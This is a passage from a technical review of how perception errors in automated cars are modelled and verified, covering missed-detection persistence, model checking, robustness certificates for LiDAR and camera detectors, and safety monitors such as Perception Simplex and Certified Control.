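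$$0.05 \times 0.8^4 \approx 0.02,$$

or 2%, which is about 65,000 times higher. Recall is 95% in both cases.

The next table applies the chain to the example car, which confirms a pedestrian too late when it misses them in three of the seven frames between 45 m and 35 m. The table uses the placeholder miss rate of 3%.

| Chance that a miss is followed by another | Chance of three or more misses in seven frames |
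|---|---|
| 3% (independent) | 0.09% |
| 50% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 3.5% |
| 95% | 3.2% |
| 100% (same pedestrians always missed) | 3.0% |

More pedestrians have a harmful gap when misses last about five frames on average than when the same 3% of people are invisible throughout, as in the last row. A developer who calculates only the two extremes, independent misses and permanent ones, could therefore underestimate the risk slightly. Most of the increase comes early, though, and at 50% the rate of late confirmations is already 28 times the rate with independent misses.

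The chain's fitted probabilities depend on the length of its time step. If labels exist only every half second, the detector in the 5% example appears to repeat a miss just 34% of the time, because many gaps end before the next label. A simulation that used that 34% at 10 frames a second would produce five misses in a row about 30 times too rarely. The developer has to convert the probabilities to the simulator's time step or, better, label every frame of some encounters.

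How long perception errors last matters more in some driving tasks than in others. *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study with hand-made error models, tested Apollo as it followed another vehicle to a red light. The error model hid that vehicle for varying lengths of time. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75% and then levelled off. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if each gap was short.

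Even brief missed detections can be unsafe if they happen often enough. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, simulated a car that holds a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Misses lasted a quarter of a second on average. When they took up about 11% of the time, all four controllers kept the distance under control. When they took up 43% of the time, but were individually no longer on average, the three standard controllers failed, in some cases with a collision within seconds.

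The fourth controller, which Yan and colleagues designed using the Markov chain itself, remained stable. They proved that its average squared error in speed and distance is bounded. A bound on the average does not exclude a rare large error, so the safety case would still need a limit on the probability of a crash. Designing the controller also requires knowing the miss rates in advance, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that these change with weather, traffic and light.

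### Tempe: detections without a stable track

In March 2018 an experimental automated car hit and killed a pedestrian crossing a road in poor light in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in 2019. According to Piazzoni and colleagues, the investigation found that the car's decision-making could not cope with realistic perception errors.

An error model reproduced the failure by detecting a crossing pedestrian in every frame but sometimes losing the link to the previous detections. The driving software then treats the pedestrian as a new object with no history, so it can't estimate the person's speed or direction and doesn't predict that the person will cross the car's path. As the chance of losing the link approached one half per frame, Apollo stopped braking for the pedestrian.

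Suppose the software needs five linked detections in a row to estimate a walking speed. If it loses the link 10% of the time, it gets them about half a second after the first detection. If it loses the link half of the time, it needs 3 s on average, and a car at 50 km/h travels 42 m in that time.

Recall in this experiment was 100%, so a certificate that the detector finds the pedestrian could have held for every frame, and the car would still have driven on. The example requirement's rule about confirming tracks guards against this, but a developer should also require the track to persist until the car has stopped or passed the pedestrian.

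Frequent, brief track losses did far less harm when Apollo was following another vehicle. That vehicle was always in the car's path, so Apollo could react without predicting where it would go. A pedestrian on the pavement is not yet in the path, so Apollo has to predict their movement. Track losses that may be acceptable on a motorway can therefore cause a fatal collision at a crossing.

The 2020 experiments also included a pedestrian standing in the middle of the road, and the car failed that test even with perfect perception. The fault was in the driving software, so a better detector would not have fixed it. Any closed-loop test therefore needs error-free runs as a baseline. For a crossing pedestrian, random range errors with a standard deviation of up to 12% made little difference to safety, which seems to conflict with the later result for the camera. But the hand-made errors averaged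 out to zero, while the later model allowed errors that did not. A consistent error can make the car misjudge the pedestrian's path, while errors of the same size that average out may do little harm.

### From a confusion matrix to a probability of stopping

Simulation samples possible encounters, while a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM or Storm calculates the probability of an outcome over all of them. This requires the developer to describe the car, the road and the detector with a finite number of states.

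Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, started from a confusion matrix, a table that many developers already have. Each entry $C(y, x)$ is the share of objects of true class $x$ that the detector labels as $y$. The controller takes the label $y$ and the car's present state $s$ and moves the car to a next state. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ is then the sum over all labels that cause this move:

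$$\Pr(s \to s') = \sum_{y\,:\,K(s,y)=s'} C(y,x)$$

Here $K(s,y)$ is the state that the controller and the car's dynamics produce. The model checker uses these probabilities to calculate the total probability of all possible state sequences that meet a formal requirement, such as "the car stops before the crossing if a pedestrian is there".

In their example, a car drives along a row of 65 cells towards a stretch of pavement that contains a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop in one particular cell if there is a pedestrian and must not stop otherwise. Its speed changes by at most one cell per step. The detector labels a pedestrian correctly two thirds of the time, as another object 13% of the time and as nothing 20% of the time.

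The probability of stopping correctly generally falls as the car's starting speed and maximum speed rise. A faster car looks at the pavement fewer times before it arrives and has less time to recover from a wrong label. Some wrong labels help, however. The car also slows down for "other object", so mistaking the pedestrian for a litter bin does no harm until the last step. At the highest starting speed, the car has to slow down at each of nine steps and then see a pedestrian at the tenth:

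$$\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^9 \times \tfrac{10}{15} \approx 0.09$$

The expression equals 0.0895, not the 0.895 printed in the paper, so the car stops correctly in about 9% of approaches rather than 90%.

Badithela and colleagues then varied precision and recall with the maximum speed fixed at five cells per step. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also to stop unnecessarily. No detector setting was best for both requirements, so the risk budget has to determine which one to use.

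The method draws a new label at every step, independently of the last one. This assumption is optimistic for a tracker that has to collect detections in time, but pessimistic here. If the detector's first label lasted for the whole approach, the fast car would stop correctly two thirds of the time instead of 9%, because no later label could contradict a correct first one. Developers can't assume that the error always goes in the same direction, so it is safer to add the previous label to the state and let the model checker handle persistence directly. This makes the model larger, but model checkers can handle very large models.

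*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A neural network estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it points. The researchers built confusion matrices for both estimates from 11,108 images, then used PRISM to calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far. A query covering 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second, because the size of the network does not affect the size of the model that PRISM checks.

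They also modelled a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. About 82% of images pass. After a rejection the system takes another image, and it gives up after a set number of rejections in a row. This lowered the calculated chance of an error, and the chance of giving up was very small. But the model assumes that each image passes or fails independently of the others, in which case the chance of ten rejections in ten attempts would be about 3 in 100 million. If low sun causes one rejection, it will probably cause the next nine as well.

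The analysis treats the measured rates as exact, so Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to calculate confidence intervals for the result. The software could not get beyond four time steps within two hours. The interval calculation also left out errors that never occurred in the data. The network never mistook a heading to one side for a heading to the other in 2,101 images, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.14%. At that rate, an aircraft or car that makes decisions all day would often encounter this error.

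### Models that stay on the safe side

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues addressed several of these weaknesses in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) by replacing each detection probability with an interval. They divided the distance to an obstacle into bins and calculated an exact binomial confidence interval for the detection rate in each one. They then widened every interval to allow for change within the bin, since a detector may do much better at 30 m than at 35 m. The model checker assumes the worst values inside the intervals, which gives a lower limit on the probability that the car stops in time.

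Narrow bins contain less data, so their confidence intervals are wider, but the intervals for wide bins must be expanded more to allow for change within each bin. To be 95% confident in the final result with 20 bins, each interval has to hold with 99.75% confidence, because the chances of error add up across the bins.

One test of the method used CARLA, a driving simulator, with the image detector YOLO11 and a stopped car ahead. Starting 50 m away at 20 m/s, the approaching car crashed in 330 of 500 runs. The interval from the full method contained the true value for every bin width, while a simpler model that used the measured detection rates directly never did. Without the widening step, the method worked only for small bins. These results are strong evidence for including both steps, although the full method's intervals became quite wide for large bins.

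The detection data came from 500 approaches that produced 181,000 images, or roughly nine images per approach in each 5 m bin. The binomial interval is calculated as if those nine were independent trials, but they show the same car from almost the same place. With real pedestrians, who differ in clothing and posture, the interval would understate the uncertainty. A developer could calculate it from the number of encounters instead of the number of frames.

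Averaging over conditions also creates false confidence. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) separated bright images from dark ones for the same taxiing system. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. Over two stretches of 20 steps each, starting near the ideal position, the chance of an error was at most 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. A model built from the pooled images gave 31%, well above the figure for bright light and well below the one for the dark.

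They also analysed a model racing car that steers by a simulated LiDAR with 21 readings per scan. They calculated a separate summary matrix for left turns, right turns and straights, then multiplied the matrices to get the result for any track. The chance of an error was at most 34% on a track of four left turns and at most 7% on one of four right turns. The car might be acceptable for clockwise racing, but it needs work before it races anticlockwise.

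Watson and colleagues also give a bound that holds when the order of the scenarios is unknown. If the chance of an error in each scenario is at most $\varepsilon$ from every permitted starting condition, and each error-free scenario leaves the car in a permitted starting condition, then the chance of an error over $k$ scenarios is at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$. For a car driving in town, the scenarios could be dry streets, rain and dusk. The racing car's controller always had correct information about which kind of turn it was in, but a real car would have to detect rain or dusk with its own sensors.

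All these models describe the conditions in which their data was collected. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check whether a model still fits in a new place. The developer collects new labelled data there and uses Bayesian statistics to calculate, for each state, the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old model's intervals. The safety result then consists of a probability that the system is safe if the model is valid and a probability that the model is valid.

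For instance, suppose the model allows a miss rate of 2–4% for pedestrians between 35 and 45 m. If the detector misses 60 of 1,000 pedestrians at that range in a new town, the probability that the true miss rate there is within the model's limits is well under 1%. If the data include only ten pedestrians and no misses, the probability is 16%, assuming all miss rates were equally likely beforehand. This probability is low because ten pedestrians provide almost no information about the miss rate in the town.

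Because of such poorly covered states, Peper and colleagues recommend using the median of the probabilities over all states as the overall score. The median works for detecting that an environment has changed, but it is too weak for a pedestrian safety case because it could be high while the model is wrong about the one range band in which the car has to confirm the pedestrian. A developer should require enough data in each safety-critical state and report the result for each one separately.

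### Limits that hold in every state

A perception contract specifies how accurate perception has to be for the controller to keep the car safe. The safety proof then assumes that perception is always at least that accurate. Peper and colleagues describe such contracts as limits on the estimator's error that are sufficient to verify the closed loop.

A contract for the example car could require that, from 45 m until the car has stopped, the tracker always reports the pedestrian and never places them more than 0.5 m too far away. If the planner aims to stop 2 m short of the reported position, and the brakes perform as specified, the car stops at least 1.5 m short of the real one. The proof covers every sequence of errors the contract allows, so it doesn't require miss rates or an assumption that errors are independent.

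However, a single violation of the contract removes the guarantee. Watson and colleagues point out that a contract cannot be used to determine how safe a system is when its components fail to meet it. A detector that satisfies the contract in 99.9% of frames might be very safe or not safe at all. A developer can make the contract more tolerant, for example by allowing two misses in any seven frames, but the detector will eventually miss some pedestrian more often than that. The developer could use the contract to define which error sequences are harmless and a probabilistic model to estimate how often the others occur.

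The two approaches also need different things from a certificate. A probabilistic model needs an error rate under stated conditions, such as the share of pedestrians missed between 35 and 45 m in light rain. If a developer has certified 94% of a representative set of frames for that range, and the perturbation set covers the rain's effects, the model can use a miss rate of at most 6% plus an allowance for sampling error. The certificates do not give the probability that one miss follows another, so the developer still has to measure it or assume the worst case.

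A contract needs a bound on position error in every state the car can reach. Some certificates provide this bound for the frames they cover. Suppose a certificate guarantees an IoU of at least 0.5 for a pedestrian whose true box is 60 cm deep along the line of travel. If the near side of an aligned detected box were more than 30 cm too far away, the detected box would leave out over half of the true box, and the IoU would be below 0.5. The near side is therefore at most 30 cm too far away, which satisfies the contract's 0.5 m bound. Extending the bound from recorded frames to every frame the car might encounter is a much larger step than deriving it from IoU.

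### How an error model goes wrong

Piazzoni and colleagues set a demanding standard for error models, requiring that the car behave as it would with the real perception system. When the model is fitted to real data, only physical tests can check this fully. A weaker check compares the size and distribution of the modelled errors with those of the real system, and what it can find depends on the choice of distributions.

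An error model should match the lengths of the detector's gaps, or runs of missed frames, as well as its detection rates. Over 10,000 consecutive frames with a pedestrian in view (17 minutes at 10 frames a second), a detector with the 5% miss rate and 80% persistence used earlier would produce about 40 gaps of five frames or more. A model with the same miss rate but independent misses would almost certainly produce none. Counting gaps by length is easy, and it exposes the most dangerous mistake in the model, assuming that misses are independent. As with recall, the developer should count gaps separately for each kind of pedestrian.

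Some perception errors are missing from the simulations because nobody modelled them. The 2023 model only alters objects that exist, so it can never make the car brake for a phantom object. If road recordings contain phantom objects but the simulations contain no unnecessary braking, the model is incomplete. The model also processes each object separately, although heavy rain or a dirty sensor can hide several people at once. Measuring how often the real detector misses two neighbouring pedestrians together would show whether this matters.

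The closed loop can also take the car into states that the recordings hardly cover. People rarely drive straight at a pedestrian at 50 km/h from 15 m away, but a simulated car does so after missing the pedestrian for a long time. The error rates used for that state may come from neighbouring cells or from pedestrians on the pavement. To find such cases, the developer can list the states that occur in simulated crashes and count the recorded frames of each.

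For the physical test, the developer can have the car approach a pedestrian dummy on a closed track and record where the car starts to brake. If the real car often brakes later than the simulated one, the error model is too optimistic, even if its detection rate matches the recordings.

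## What existing guarantees for 3D perception state

Closed-loop analysis needs limits on perception errors, such as a miss rate for a probabilistic model or a position bound for a perception contract. A published guarantee can supply such a limit only if it covers the right object at the right distance. An assessor should check six details of each guarantee: the object, its range, the changes to the frame, the detector, the output property and the confidence level. For the example car, the most important range is 35 to 45 m, where the detector must find pedestrians in 97% of frames and place them at most 0.5 m too far away.

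### Certificates for single objects

Early certificates for point clouds dealt with one object at a time. In *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*, Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021) introduced 3DCertify, which they describe as the first verifier for point cloud models. They applied it to PointNet, which classifies an object, for example as a chair, from its points. As the object turns, each point moves along an arc. 3DCertify encloses the arc between two bounds that are linear in the angle, passes the enclosed region through the network layer by layer, and checks that every possible output has the correct class. For rotations of up to 60° either way, this check succeeded for 95.7% of the point clouds, and each success is a formal proof, so it has no confidence level.

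*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists PointGuard among the randomised-smoothing methods for point clouds. PointGuard protects against changes to a few points by classifying many random subsets of the points and taking a majority vote. Suppose an object has 1,000 points, each subset contains 20, and 90% of the subsets give the correct class. An attacker who alters ten points can affect only the 18% of subsets that include one of them, so at least 72% still give the correct class. The method needs many points, but a pedestrian 40 m away reflects only about 22 pulses. If an attacker alters three of the resulting points, more than half of all five-point subsets contain an altered point.

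Classifying an isolated object leaves out much of what a detector must do. The classifier receives points that have already been separated from the road, the parked cars and the wall behind, whereas in a street scene the detector must separate them itself. The detector's usual mistake is to miss the object, which a classifier cannot do because it must choose a class. A class label also doesn't include the object's position. Rotating an isolated point cloud keeps the same points, but when a pedestrian turns around, the LiDAR records points from a different side of the body.

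### How COMMIT certifies a whole scene

Huang and colleagues certified median-smoothed versions of four detectors that process a complete scene with a car ahead. MonoCon uses a camera, SECOND uses LiDAR, and the fusion models CLOCs and FocalsConv use both.

The earlier bound for a point cloud extends to two sensors, each with its own noise. Let the standard deviation be $\sigma_x$ for the image and $\sigma_p$ for the points, and suppose a change to the scene alters the image by at most $M_x$ and the point cloud by at most $M_p$. Measured in units of the noise, the combined change is at most

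$$s = \sqrt{(M_x/\sigma_x)^2 + (M_p/\sigma_p)^2}.$$

If the smoothed detector returns the score at quantile $q$ (0.5 for the median), its score on the changed frame is at least the original frame's score at the lower quantile $q' = \Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q) - s)$. For the median, with both standard deviations at 0.25, an image change of 0.10 and a point-cloud change of 0.15, $q'$ is the 24th percentile.

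To cover a whole range of rotations, the method works through it in small cells.

1. Divide the 60° from −30° to +30° into 600 cells of 0.1°, and produce a frame at each grid angle.
2. Measure how much the image and the point cloud differ between neighbouring grid angles. The largest differences give $M_x$ and $M_p$.
3. Run the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of each grid frame and estimate the score at quantile $q'$.
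4. Take the lowest of these scores. If it is above 0.8, the smoothed detector reports the car at every angle in the range.

For changes in distance, the cells are 1 cm long and the range is 10 to 15 m.

The second step assumes that, within a cell, no two frames differ by more than the frames at its ends. Huang and colleagues tested this at six places in the simulator, but their plots show only differences between images. LiDAR data can change more abruptly than images do. When a car turns slightly, a pulse that used to hit its edge may miss it and return from a wall 20 m behind. If $\sigma_p$ is 0.25 m, that single point has moved by 80 times $\sigma_p$, and the formula gives no useful bound. Huang and colleagues obtained useful bounds in simulation, so an assessor should ask how they matched the points in neighbouring frames and whether the same matching would work on real sweeps.

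The method applies the quantile bound to each box coordinate from both sides, which gives intervals for the centre, size and heading. It then divides the smallest possible overlap with the true box by the largest possible union to get a lower bound on IoU.

The IoU limit is much more pessimistic for a pedestrian than for a car, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the certified size, height and heading are exact, and the centre may be off by 10 cm lengthwise and 10 cm sideways.

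| Object | True worst-case IoU | Limit from the published formula |
|---|---|---|
| Car, 4.0 m × 1.8 m | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Pedestrian, 0.6 m × 0.6 m | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The formula loses so much because it subtracts the area of every place the box might extend to, although the box cannot be in all of those places at once. For a safety case, using the coordinate intervals directly would be better than using IoU. The method already computes these intervals as an intermediate result, and they prove that the centre is at most 10 cm off, well within the example requirement's limit of 0.5 m.

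### What COMMIT found

Huang and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA to generate 62 scenarios for each kind of change, varying the car's colour and the presence of buildings and pedestrians. The table gives the share of scenarios with a guarantee over the full range, at 95% confidence.

| Detector | Score above 0.8, ±30° | IoU above 0.5, ±30° | Score above 0.8, 10–15 m | IoU above 0.5, 10–15 m |
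|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon (camera) | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND (LiDAR) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs (both) | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv (both) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the unchanged frames, all four detectors scored 100% on both measures, so a developer could not choose between them from those scores alone.

The zeros for SECOND matter most for a LiDAR detector. Those for its score can't be blamed on a weak proof, because when Huang and colleagues tried many individual angles and distances, the smoothed detector's score fell below 0.8 somewhere in every scenario. But its box stayed accurate, with a guaranteed IoU above 0.5 in all 62 scenarios for rotations up to 20°, so SECOND had located the car but given it a low score. A lower threshold might turn some of the zeros into guarantees but would also produce more false positives, and the relevant threshold is the one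 the vehicle will use.

The proof is less tight for CLOCs at 10 to 15 m. In tests at every millimetre, the smoothed detector kept its score in 52 of the 62 scenarios, but the certificate covers only 38. The other 14 of those 52 are undecided because the detector could still fail between the tested distances.

A pedestrian detector needs a sufficient score and a sufficiently accurate position in the same frame, but the published percentages are for each separately. CLOCs has a guaranteed score in 38 scenarios and a guaranteed IoU in 30, so as few as six scenarios, or 10% of the total, could have both. Under rotation, FocalsConv has a guaranteed score in 100% of scenarios but a guaranteed IoU in 0%, so no scenario has both.

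If the 95% confidence level applies to each scenario, about three of the 62 results could be false guarantees. Raising it to 99.9% would require only a modest number of extra noisy copies, so a developer has little reason to accept 95% in a safety case.

### From a simulated car to a real pedestrian

COMMIT's certificates stop at 15 m, but the example car has to confirm a pedestrian between 45 and 35 m away. Huang and colleagues certified only a leading car, although their training data also contained pedestrians. The certified scenes come from the same simulated town as the training data, and the images are 64 by 87 pixels. These results don't support a figure for real streets.

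A developer could apply the method to pedestrians but would have to reduce the noise. With a $\sigma_p$ of 0.25 m, about a third of the points move sideways by more than 25 cm, half the width of an adult, so a pedestrian loses its shape under noise that leaves a car's shape intact. Reducing $\sigma_p$ to 5 cm weakens the bound, but it helps that a distant pedestrian has few points. Moving each of 22 points by 1 cm is a change of 4.7 cm by the certificate's measure, so the 17th percentile of the detector's scores would have to clear the threshold. It is an open question whether a detector scores well enough on 22 noisy points, and pulses that jump to the background remain an open problem. PointGuard handles those jumps better because it counts altered points, so a point that moves 20 m counts the same as one that moves 1 cm.

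Computing time limits how many certificates can be produced. Certifying one rotation scenario takes 600,000 passes through the network, which at 20 passes a second is more than eight hours for one pedestrian in one pose. The work divides easily among many processors, but certifying 1,000 frames this way would still take about 350 processor-days.

The car also has to run the smoothed detector. Huang and colleagues regard this as efficient because the many cells matter only before deployment. A developer could save computing time by using only 100 noisy copies per frame, but the computed median could then fall anywhere between roughly the 40th and 60th percentiles of the true distribution. A certificate for the exact median does not cover that variation. To leave a margin for it, the developer could instead certify the 35th percentile by setting $q$ to 0.35 in the formula.

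### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

Certified defences for object detection were "still at an early stage" in July 2026, according to *LipSSD*. The paper's camera detector limits how much the class scores can change in response to a given change in the image. Combined with training on attacked images, this improved mean average precision under unfamiliar attacks by up to 15 points over a standard detector trained the same way. The method doesn't need thousands of noisy copies of each image, which makes it attractive for use in a car. But the paper provides no certificates, and the method doesn't constrain the part of the network that positions the boxes.

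In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) attacked recent LiDAR detectors and found that those without predefined anchor boxes resisted poorly. Such tests can refute a robustness claim by finding a failure within the perturbation set, but they can't establish one, because a better attack might succeed where the tested attacks failed.

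Other recent work offers a different kind of guarantee, which covers new frames from the same conditions instead of altered versions of one recorded frame. Conformal risk control sets the detector's score threshold using $n$ labelled calibration frames. It picks the highest threshold $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\tau) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\hat{R}(\tau)$ is the average share of objects missed per frame and $\alpha$ is the permitted share. The expected share of misses in a new frame is then at most $\alpha$, provided that the new frame comes from the same distribution as the calibration frames. With 500 frames and a limit of 3%, the detector may miss 2.8% in calibration. For the 0.001% that the crash budget demands per encounter, the method would need at least 99,999 independent calibration encounters, even if the detector missed nobody.

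This guarantee matches the recall requirement better than COMMIT does, because objects the detector misses count as errors. False positives don't count, so the guarantee holds even when the detector labels the moon as a kite, as in an image shown in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025).

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, tested such a guarantee on a camera detector, allowing it to miss 20% of objects. The detector missed 25% in fog with a single threshold for all weather, and between 28% and 36% at night with a threshold calibrated on clear days. Separate thresholds for each condition brought the miss rate back within the limit, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image in bad weather and 43 to 117 at night. At 10 frames a second, 117 per image is more than 1,000 false alarms a second, and the 20% limit is nearly seven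 times the 3% allowed between 35 and 45 m. The car would also need to recognise the weather to choose a threshold, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not isolate fog.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, used real LiDAR data from KITTI and nuScenes. They trained several PointPillars networks to detect cars and rejected detections on which the networks disagreed or had little confidence. They used a statistical procedure to choose the rejection threshold so that, with a stated probability, the average share of wrong detections per frame stayed below a limit. They then tested whether a threshold chosen in one condition still met the limit in another.

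They treated every frame as independent and found that some thresholds failed to meet the limit when moved from near to far objects or from clear weather to rain. The thresholds that did meet it rejected most of the correct detections. A frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones, so a detector that rejects everything passes. The guarantee limits only false positives, so a developer who cites it for pedestrians may be relying on a detector that meets the limit by rejecting correct detections of people.

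However, frames from the same recording are not independent, so Patel and Jung also counted whole sequences. To show at 95% confidence that the wrong share is below 1%, a developer needs at least 299 independent sequences with no wrong accepted detections. Neither dataset had enough sequences for any of their target limits.

Compared with COMMIT, the work from these two years adds real data and separate results for each condition, and it states how many false alarms come with its guarantees. None of these studies certifies pedestrian detection in LiDAR data at the range the example car needs.

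### A simple detector with a provable minimum height

A developer can also leave the network uncertified and add a simpler detector that engineers can analyse. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) take this approach in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, using Depth Clustering, a LiDAR algorithm with no neural network. They argue that emergency braking requires only the distance to an obstacle and the part of the road it blocks, not whether it is a person or a van.

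The algorithm's first step separates road from obstacles. It takes the returns in one vertical column, starting with the lowest beam, and calculates the slope from each point to the next. On a flat road the slope is near zero. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, which Bansal and colleagues set at 10°, the algorithm marks the upper point and everything above it as an obstacle.

A laser mounted at height $H_L$ and tilted down by an angle $\xi_r$ reaches distance $D$ at a height of

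$$H_r(D) = H_L - D\tan\xi_r.$$

Bansal and colleagues proved that an upright obstacle on level ground is detected in exactly two cases. Either two beams hit it, which makes the slope between the two hit points vertical, or one beam hits it and the slope from the last point on the road up to the hit point exceeds the threshold.

With a sensor 2.18 m high, beams 0.3° apart and an obstacle 45 m away, detection depends on where the last beam on the road lands. If it lands at 44 m, the next beam hits the obstacle 19 cm above the ground. The slope between the two points is 10.6°, just steep enough for the algorithm to detect the obstacle. If the last beam on the road lands at 43 m, the next one hits at 13 cm, the slope is only 4°, and the algorithm treats the point as road. Detection then requires another beam, which arrives 37 cm above the ground, so an obstacle shorter than that would go undetected.

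For the 64-beam LiDAR in the Waymo Open Dataset, the minimum height stays below 0.5 m up to the sensor's 75 m limit. Bansal and colleagues extended the proof to sloping surfaces, objects with a gap beneath them, hills and small range errors. Almost any pedestrian who is standing, sitting or in a wheelchair is taller than 0.5 m, but the example requirement also includes people lying on the road, who are not.

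Three conditions have to hold.

- Every pulse that hits a solid surface within range comes back strongly enough for the sensor to record it. Rain, fog, dust and smoke can violate this condition, as can very absorbent, reflective or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle is wide enough for a pulse to hit it. At 75 m, this means about 17 cm.
- At least one point lies on the road in front of the obstacle. For the roof LiDAR alone, this excludes the nearest 6.7 m.

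The first condition is the most likely to fail for pedestrians. The wet black coat, used earlier as an example of a functional insufficiency in a neural detector, would defeat this algorithm in the same way. But the condition is explicit in the proof, so the developer can test coats with a LiDAR on a track and measure when it fails. With a neural network, even a good return from the coat would not guarantee a detection.

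Bansal and colleagues also tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data. In 7,565 cases, a labelled road user posed a collision risk. The automatic comparison counted 7,402 of these as detected and 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand and judged that none was a real miss. They attributed 153 to labels larger than the real object and ten to one vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes.

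This result supports the proof, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers re-examined the apparent failures but not the apparent successes, so their corrections could only improve the score. Many of the 7,565 cases show the same road users in successive frames, so the cases are not independent. If the 16 scenes are treated as the independent units instead, zero failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 17% of scenes. The test also allowed the algorithm to place an obstacle too far away by 10 cm plus 5% of its distance, which is 2.35 m at 45 m. Beyond 8 m, this tolerance exceeds the 0.5 m in the example requirement, so the car would have to stop correspondingly earlier.

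### Perception Simplex: braking for what the network missed

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) runs this algorithm alongside a complete driving system. The neural detector and planner drive the car as usual, while a safety layer runs Depth Clustering and compares its list of objects with the detector's. If Depth Clustering reports an obstacle that the detector has missed and the car could hit, the safety layer brakes.

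The guarantee covers stationary obstacles above a chosen height, and holds as long as the car can stop within the range at which Depth Clustering is certain to detect them. The speed limit comes from the same formula as the safe speed for passing a parked van. For an obstacle 0.75 m high, Bansal and colleagues obtained a limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) in simulation. Working backwards from that speed gives a guaranteed detection range of only about 21 m. This range depends on the simulated LiDAR, the gap under the obstacle (in this case, the rear of a car), and a cautious straight-line approximation. A LiDAR with more beams would extend it.

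The speed limit assumes braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 10 ms. In the paper's measurements, the safety layer took up to 38 ms to detect obstacles and up to 10 ms more to react, but using these times lowers the limit only to 17.4 m/s (63 km/h). The example car's brakes lower it more. With their half-second delay and a wait of up to 0.1 s for the next sweep, the car can stop within 21 m from 46 km/h on a dry road and 39 km/h on a wet one.

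To test the design, the researchers deleted objects from the network's output in a simulator and varied the starting speed and distance. Below the speed limit, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the start. Above it, some runs ended in collisions that immediate braking would have avoided.

The safety layer stops intervening as soon as the network reports the object. If the network detects a pedestrian but the planner wrongly predicts that the person will stay on the pavement, nothing overrides the planner. The safety layer might not have intervened in the fatal Tempe crash, in which the software detected a pedestrian but failed to track them consistently. The guarantee also excludes pedestrians who walk towards the car, though early braking would still reduce the impact speed.

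False positives are the main unknown. Bansal and colleagues report some extra braking, with little effect on speed, in a drive past an obstacle in the next lane, but they give no false-positive rate per hour. Their proof covers only the step that separates road from obstacles. The full algorithm then groups points and filters out noise, partly to reduce false positives, but the filter could also delete a small real obstacle. A developer has to either extend the proof to the filter or leave the filter out and accept more needless braking. Waiting for five detections, as the example car's tracker does, would remove many false alarms but use up 5.6 m of the stopping distance at 50 km/h.

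### Certified Control: evidence that the road is clear

Under *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021), the car may continue only if its main software can show that the road ahead is empty. The software selects LiDAR points that support this claim and sends them to a small, trusted monitor. Jackson and colleagues call the selection a certificate, but "evidence bundle" is a less confusing name because it consists of current measurements and guarantees nothing about a detector.

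Every LiDAR return shows that nothing solid stood between the sensor and the point of reflection. The monitor therefore checks three things.

- **Distance:** every point in the bundle lies beyond the car's stopping distance.
- **Spread:** the points reach from one side of the lane to the other and from the bottom to the top of the area to be checked.
- **Density:** no gap between neighbouring points is larger than a set limit.

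If all three hold, no obstacle that is both wider and taller than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. The sensor signs each measurement, so faulty software can omit points but cannot add false ones. If it omits the points on a real obstacle, the bundle has a hole and the density check fails.

The monitor has 32 lines of code, while the software that prepares the bundle has 2,162, including libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the code performs the checks correctly. They used an automated solver to confirm that the checks imply the safety property for arrays of up to 100 points. An assessor should make sure that the arrays in the real car are no larger.

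They tested the system on a one-tenth-scale model car, dropping confetti to imitate snow. The main software recognised the confetti and filtered it out, and the monitor still accepted the remaining points. When they made the software wrongly filter out plastic cables representing fallen branches, the monitor rejected the bundle. The test shows that the mechanism works but doesn't provide a failure rate for a full-sized car.

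This design has an advantage over Depth Clustering when a pedestrian wears a black coat. If the coat returns no pulses, the car brakes because data is missing, whereas the other methods would treat the gap as empty road.

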